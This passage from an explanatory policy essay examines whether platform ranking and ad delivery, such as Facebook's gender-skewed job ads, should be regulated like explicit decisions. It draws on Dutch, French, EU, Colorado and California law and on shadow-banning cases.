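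Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for government enforcement because people who never saw an ad rarely know they have a claim. Federal employment law also mainly regulates employers, unions and employment agencies, and a platform that delivers a job ad may be none of these. Brody therefore urges state attorneys general and civil rights groups to use state law. The District of Columbia's law is useful here because it lets a public-interest organization sue on behalf of a class of consumers. The Equal Rights Center could therefore sue without finding a Black user who could prove which college ad she had missed.

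### Job ads in Europe

European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, and two national bodies have applied it to Facebook's job ads. Their evidence came from Global Witness, a UK campaign group. Arab News reported that in the group's first UK tests, men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots, while women made up 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw one for psychologists.

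Global Witness complained to the UK's equality and data protection regulators, with a barrister's opinion that the facts raised a "strong suspicion" that Facebook had broken the Equality Act. Facebook replied that its system is designed to show people the ads that will interest them most.

In early 2023 the group repeated the tests in France and the Netherlands, running ads for two days at a time, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* recounts. The ads linked to real vacancies and had gender-neutral wording and pictures. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% for jobs such as preschool teacher.

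Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) stresses that the group had to choose one of Facebook's campaign objectives to run the ads. This makes it harder for Facebook to blame the advertiser's choice. But unlike the job-ad audit by Imana and colleagues, the tests didn't pair jobs with similar requirements, so they are weaker evidence against a defence based on qualifications.

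### The Dutch and French decisions

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook in Europe, had discriminated indirectly by gender. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organization, had brought the complaint. The evidence was sufficient because Dutch equality law requires a complainant only to present facts that create a presumption of discrimination, which the other side then has to refute.

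*The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, by the complainants' law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, sets out the Institute's reasoning. Offering job ads on Facebook is a service, so equal treatment law applies to the company that offers it. The Global Witness tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination. Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs and didn't refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute concluded that Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes people and to take measures that neutralize the effect.

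Under the American approach, the Equal Rights Center has to prove its allegations about software that Meta keeps secret. The Dutch approach places the burden on Meta, the only party that can see the whole process, and Meta lost because it had the records and didn't use them to clear itself. The duty to monitor goes further, since a company that has never checked its delivery can't excuse itself by saying it was unaware of the skew.

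The complainants' tests had also found that some age groups saw certain ads more than others, but the Institute found no age discrimination, according to Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview with Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann. Meta had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

The decision is not legally binding, though a Dutch court that heard the case would have to consider it. In *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Dotto quotes a Dutch lawyer who thought the decision could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change particular algorithms. Meta declined to comment, but had earlier pointed out that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender, which doesn't answer a complaint about delivery. A Global Witness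 campaigner called it "outrageous" that Meta had adjusted its algorithm for job ads in the US but not elsewhere. The US adjustment may do less for job ads than she supposed, since it removed little of the skew when Imana and colleagues tested it.

France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (quoted in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*) and that this was indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France ensure job ads don't discriminate, and gave them three months to respond with measures. Meta rejected the decision, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

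That deadline passed in January 2026. In October, Bannor told Anadolu Agency that the Dutch decision was the first in Europe to hold a big technology company to account under a country's equal treatment law. There is no mention in the interview of any change to Facebook's delivery of job ads in either country, or of a court order requiring one.

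## Whether ranking should be governed like an explicit decision

The Dutch and French rulings on Facebook's job ads came long after most employers would have filled the vacancies. An employer that rejects an applicant often has duties that apply sooner, even if no one complains. Depending on the country and the sector, it may have to notify the applicant, give reasons, hear an appeal, keep records and test its methods for bias. A platform usually has none of these duties toward someone it never shows the vacancy.

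### Which duties work at scale

A feed could not feasibly notify users of everything it left out. Suppose someone opens X's feed ten times a day, and the system considers 1,700 posts each time and shows 50. Full notice would mean 16,500 messages a day, which software would then have to rank. Notice is also redundant for a job ad, because telling a woman that Facebook did not show her a sawmill vacancy tells her about the vacancy. Facebook might as well show her the ad. A public list of job ads would be a simpler way to inform people, though only those who think to search it. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to keep a searchable public archive of their ads.

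Reasons given to each viewer individually would be accurate but of little use. Viewer B in the earlier auction example missed a job ad because a rival ad scored slightly higher, and B can't use that information to correct anything. B would learn more from a general account of which signals count and how heavily, and providing one would cost the platform almost nothing per person.

An appeal only makes sense if a reviewer can still change the outcome. By the time anyone could review the choice of an ad, the viewer has closed the page. But a label on an account or a penalty on its reach can last for days or months, and a reviewer can lift it.

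Keeping records is more practical, since platforms already count impressions to bill advertisers. Storing every rejected candidate with its score would take far more space, but a random sample would be enough for auditors. A platform whose users open their feeds a billion times a day could keep one complete list in 10,000 and still have 100,000 a day.

Testing for bias works better in ranking than in hiring at many firms. A platform that shows an ad 100,000 times can tell bias from luck, but a firm that hires four people a year can't. Duties that concern groups therefore carry over fairly well from explicit decisions to ranking. Duties owed to one person mostly don't, except where the system has attached something lasting to that person or to something they posted.

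### The case for treating ranking as a decision

A ranking system selects among alternatives by criteria that its owner sets. When X raised its penalty for "not interested" clicks, some posts moved above others without any change in what users wanted. Nobody at X looked at those posts, but when an employer sets a minimum test score, the resulting rejections are the employer's decisions even if nobody looked at the applicants. Colorado's statute on automated decisions, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), reflects this principle for explicit decisions. It lists rankings among the outputs it covers, and ranking among the ways software can affect an outcome.

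A ranking choice can also limit access as much as an explicit refusal. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women in a region would apply for a job if they saw it advertised. If everyone sees the ad but the employer's software discards 80% of the women's applications, the employer chooses from 1,000 men and 200 women. The pool is the same if the platform shows the ad to all the men but only a fifth of the women. The cases differ in that some of the 800 women who missed the ad will hear of the job from someone else, whereas a discarded application stays discarded. But the women who missed the ad are less likely to find out what happened.

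If the law regulates refusals but not omissions, anyone can avoid it by moving the exclusion to an earlier stage. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would escape the rule because it didn't make the final choice, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

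The SCHUFA reasoning applies only partly to ad delivery. Like a credit score, a click prediction is a number about one person, and an auction acts on it automatically. But a poor credit score can determine whether someone gets a loan, while a low click prediction only reduces the chance that an ad wins one slot, and more slots open later the same day.

The incentive is easier to see in recruitment. An employer that filters applications with software may soon have to explain its rejections. If it instead asks a platform to find "likely applicants", it can end up with a similarly narrow pool without having to explain why others were left out. The audits contain no evidence that employers do this deliberately, but it can happen without intent because choosing the conversion objective is routine.

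### The objections and their best replies

A low rank is not a wrong in itself, because someone must always rank lower. The same is true of hiring. If 500 people apply for one job, 499 lose, and the law restricts only the grounds on which they lose. The Google Shopping case applied the same idea to search. Google showed its own price-comparison service in a prominent box with pictures, while rival services appeared as ordinary links and were subject to demotion algorithms that Google didn't apply to its own. The European Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page of results. In September 2024 the Court of Justice upheld a fine of €2.42 billion. The court relied on the circumstances, including Google's dominance, and did not hold that a company may never favour its own service. Google had to apply the same methods to rivals as to itself,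 but rivals did not win a right to any particular position.

That remedy also partly answers the objection that no neutral baseline exists. A court can decide whether Google treated two services alike without knowing what a perfect results page looks like. For job ads, a regulator can compare two similar ads or compare the people reached with the people eligible. Neither comparison is neutral, but a legislature can choose one openly. This answer is much weaker for a general feed, where the same posts can seem to contain a lot of news or very little depending on the baseline, as in the example of Ana. A rule on how much news a feed should contain would make a political choice of baseline look technical.

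A ranking choice usually has a tiny effect on any one person. If skewed delivery lowers each woman's chance of seeing a job ad from 10% to 8%, no individual woman has lost much. But among 500,000 women, 10,000 fewer see the ad, and the same software handles the next ad as well. This justifies a duty to examine the total effect, but not a right to compensation or a hearing for each of the 500,000 women.

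The skew may be unintentional. Intent matters for blame and can reasonably affect the size of a penalty, but disparate-impact law already allows liability without proof of intent. A platform that has measured a skew and left it alone can also no longer say that it didn't know.

The causes are also shared. An employer chooses the picture, retailers bid up the price of reaching women, and users' past clicks train the model. It would be unfair to hold the platform responsible for all of this, but only the platform knows who saw what, so it can be given the duty to measure. Shared causes needn't prevent liability either. In discrimination cases about consequential decisions, Colorado's law divides fault between the software's developer and the business that used it, according to how much each contributed. Deciding who pays for a correction is harder. If women cost more to reach because retailers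 value them more, the employer, the platform or the retailers must give something up.

Regulation can burden speech, and a law that dictated the order of posts would face the free-speech arguments that platforms already make in discrimination lawsuits. A law that required platforms to count who saw job ads would be easier to defend because it wouldn't dictate the order. Requiring them to publish the counts would be somewhat more open to challenge, since it would compel a company to say something.

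The last objection concerns privacy, and for race it is the hardest to answer. A platform can't measure racial skew without knowing or guessing its users' race, and those guesses could leak or be used for targeting. A platform can reduce the risk by keeping the estimates separate from the delivery system and adding noise to the totals, as Meta did for its housing ads, but measurements based on estimates understate the skew. It could also measure skew among volunteers who state their race, though volunteers may be unrepresentative. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that recent amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect some kinds of bias. The objection has little force for gender and age, because platforms usually have that information already.

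### How current laws draw the line

Laws differ, even within one state, on when to treat ranking like an explicit decision. The table shows how the main laws would treat a job ad that a platform delivered mostly to men, although the employer targeted everyone.

| Law | Does it cover the delivery of the ad? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, as targeted job advertising | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 |
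| California privacy rules | No, they exclude advertising | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| California employment rules | Perhaps, but the rules bind employers | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | No, it excludes advertising | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the effect on one person is significant | In force |
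| Digital Services Act | Only through general duties on platforms | In force |

California's draft rules on automated decision-making covered profiling for behavioral advertising, and they defined a significant decision to include decisions about "access to" things such as housing and jobs. The final rules dropped both provisions and state that a significant decision does not include advertising to a consumer. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the changes simplify implementation for businesses "at this time", and that the agency may return to the definition. It doesn't argue that ads have no effect on access. As a result, according to a privacy specialist quoted in AdExchanger's *Behavioral Ads Get A Break But Not A Free Pass*, algorithms for targeting ads or bidding on them don't trigger the duties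 of notice, opt-out and appeal.

A different California agency took the opposite view of job ads. Its employment rules apply to any computational process that makes or helps make employment decisions. One example they list is directing job ads to targeted groups, according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that the rules cover all employers in the state. A California sawmill that advertises on Facebook could therefore have duties under these rules for an ad that the privacy rules exempt. But if the sawmill asked Facebook to reach everyone, it is unclear whether the sawmill directed the ad to a targeted group, and it can't see enough of the delivery to check.

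Colorado's exclusion is the most revealing because its definition of a "consequential decision" is otherwise broad. The definition includes any action about a consumer that relates to access to, or selection for, an employment opportunity, which would arguably cover delivering a job ad to some people and not to others. But the statute excludes "advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search, or content moderation", a reasonable list of the ranking choices that determine who hears about an opportunity.

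For decisions its law covers, Colorado imposes many of the legal duties that usually apply to an explicit refusal. A business must give notice that it uses automated technology. If the outcome is adverse, it must describe the decision and the software's role within 30 days. The person can ask to correct wrong data and can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The business must keep records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature has budgeted for less than half of one full-time post to do the work.

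The word "search" may make the statute hard to apply. If an employer looks for engineers on a recruitment site and the site lists six in order, the list is a search result. It is also a ranking that influences whom the employer selects, which the statute covers elsewhere. The text supports both readings, and the attorney general can issue rules to resolve some of the ambiguity.

The new law also requires less of companies than Colorado's 2024 act, which it replaced. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the start date. As of mid-2026, a court order had put enforcement on hold, according to LawFuel.

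The EU's AI Act, by contrast, classes recruitment software as high-risk and expressly includes the publishing of targeted job ads, as ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* points out. High-risk status requires risk management, technical documentation and other checks before anyone complains. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026).

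Meta could still argue that its ad system isn't intended for recruitment because it is a general system that also carries job ads. The act also gives individuals a right to an explanation only when someone has made a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on them, so the woman who missed the ad would again have to show that someone had made a decision about her.

### What a hidden account can prove

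European courts have accepted that a loss of visibility can be a decision, but the cases involved a platform restricting one identifiable person. Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, posted a link on 11 October 2023 to a news article about criticism of EU plans to scan private messages for child abuse material. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post and hid Mekić's account and posts from search. X didn't tell him, and he found out because other users said they couldn't find him. Five days later a further review found the restriction unjustified, and X lifted it, again without telling him.

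He then asked X for his data and an explanation, and sued when it referred him to parts of its privacy policy. In its ruling of 4 July, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) took its test for a significant effect from guidelines by EU data protection authorities, which require an effect to be large or important enough to deserve attention. It might influence a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, last a long time or, in extreme cases, lead to exclusion or discrimination. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision-making behind the restriction, including the factors used.

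A month earlier, the Court of Appeal in Ghent had found that Meta breached Article 22 by restricting the visibility of Tom Vandendriessche, a right-wing Belgian politician (BDK Advokati, *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*). According to IRIS Merlin (2025), a European legal bulletin, the court didn't need to decide whether Meta had also discriminated against him.

Both men could point to a restriction on a named account, but the woman in the sawmill example cannot. The guidelines that the Amsterdam court used state that targeted advertising typically has no significant effect, but they also give denying someone a job opportunity as an example of a decision that may have one. Even if a court relied on the second passage, she would have to show that the system's prediction about her, rather than a rival's bid or an exhausted budget, had kept the ad from her.

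Mekić's experience also shows how much time and effort it can take to use an individual right. In April 2026, two and a half years after his five-day restriction, an appeal court was still deciding how much of its internal notes X could black out. The judges read the full notes and mostly rejected X's trade secrecy claims, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X could withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because bots might exploit the times, but it had to disclose labels that classified his content and rated his reliability for advertising. Van Bruggen (2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that the ruling applied existing law to one set of facts, and that companies could refuse requests like Mekić's only in exceptional circumstances.

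### Demotion and ordinary ranking under the Digital Services Act

A day after the privacy ruling, the same district court decided Mekić's second case, brought under the Digital Services Act. Article 17 of the act requires a platform to give reasons when it restricts someone's content for being illegal or against its terms, and it lists demotion as a form of restriction. X objected that it had hidden an account, not a particular post, but the court rejected this and awarded Mekić damages. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the act. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, notes that the court also found that X had failed to provide a single point of contact for its users.

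Article 17 doesn't apply to a post that ranks low because the system predicts few replies. For ordinary ranking, Article 27 requires only a general explanation of the main parameters and why some matter more than others. This division is sensible because it reserves individual reasons for cases where a platform has applied a rule to someone. But it depends on how the platform builds its system. X's "negativity" rule, currently switched off, would cut the scores of some strangers' posts. Authors should get reasons if the rule is a penalty for breaking X's standards, but not if it is a prediction of what readers will dislike. The post loses the same reach either way, so a platform that wants to avoid giving reasons has some incentive to move its penalties into the scoring model.

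The largest platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. In October 2025 a Dutch court found that Meta had made its version hard to use. People who chose the chronological feed lost some features, and the apps returned to the personalized feed on every restart, DutchNews.nl (2025) reported. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reviewed that ruling in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and, according to PYMNTS (2026), upheld the lower court's order. The right helps people who distrust the algorithm, but it doesn't apply to people whose posts or profiles the algorithm passes over.

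The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to treating ranking as a matter of group outcomes in its duty to assess systemic risks. The largest platforms must examine how their recommender and advertising systems affect fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and must reduce the risks they find. The act doesn't specify how to measure skew between groups or how much is allowed, so a platform can discuss discrimination in its assessment without counting, for example, how many women saw a job ad.

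### Three models and one job ad

These laws combine three models. The first attaches duties to each decision, as Colorado does for rejected applicants. The second requires a company to measure outcomes for groups. The third imposes duties only in areas such as jobs and housing, where missing out matters most.

Suppose that the sawmill's ad is open to 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and that Facebook shows it to 1,800 men and 200 women.

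| Model | What Facebook would have to do | What a woman who missed the ad would get |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for each decision | Notify 18,000 people, explain each outcome and hear appeals | News of the job, and a reason she can't act on |
| Duties to measure group outcomes | Record that women were 50% of those eligible and 10% of those reached, and do the same for every other ad | Nothing directly, but a regulator would know |
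| Duties only in listed areas | Recognize the ad as a job ad and apply the rules for such ads | A better chance of seeing the ad, if the rules require correction |

The approach in the first row would cost too much and be of too little use, for the same reasons as with feeds. It would also treat the 8,200 men who missed the ad the same as the 9,800 women who did, although only the women belong to a group that the system passed over.

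Measuring group outcomes would reveal the problem immediately. But a duty to measure everything would require Facebook to estimate users' race and report gaps even for cosmetics and country music, where few people would object to them. Because measurement alone changes nothing, the duty would also need a threshold above which the platform must justify or reduce the skew.

Limiting duties to jobs, housing and similar areas makes a threshold easier to defend. If the law allowed a skew of at most 10 percentage points and required Facebook to keep the total reach at 2,000, at least 800 of those reached would have to be women. A woman's chance of seeing the ad would rise from 2% to 8%, and a man's would fall from 18% to 12%. If reaching a man costs 3 cents and reaching a woman 3.3 cents, the campaign would cost $62.40 instead of $60.60. Tests of Meta's correction for housing ads suggest the real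 cost might be higher. Without the requirement on total reach, Facebook could comply by showing the ad to fewer men instead of more women, for instance to 300 men and 200 women.

The last two models can work together, because one sets out what a platform must do and the other sets out the areas in which it must do it. Measuring results for groups only within the listed areas would cover the sawmill ad without requiring reports on shampoo. It would reserve individual notice and appeal for people such as Mekić, whom a platform restricted by name, and for job applicants whose résumés an employer's software ranked too low for anyone to read.

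Deciding which areas to list would still be difficult. Colorado covers jobs only if they create or may create an employment relationship, so a self-employed carpenter looking for customers isn't covered. California's privacy rules include independent contracting. Meta's correction system covers credit but not education. The sawmill might also post "we're hiring" on its Facebook page instead of buying an ad, and the feed would then rank the vacancy among ordinary posts. A rule limited to paid advertising wouldn't cover that post, and extending the rule to cover it would require Facebook to identify job offers in everything its users write.
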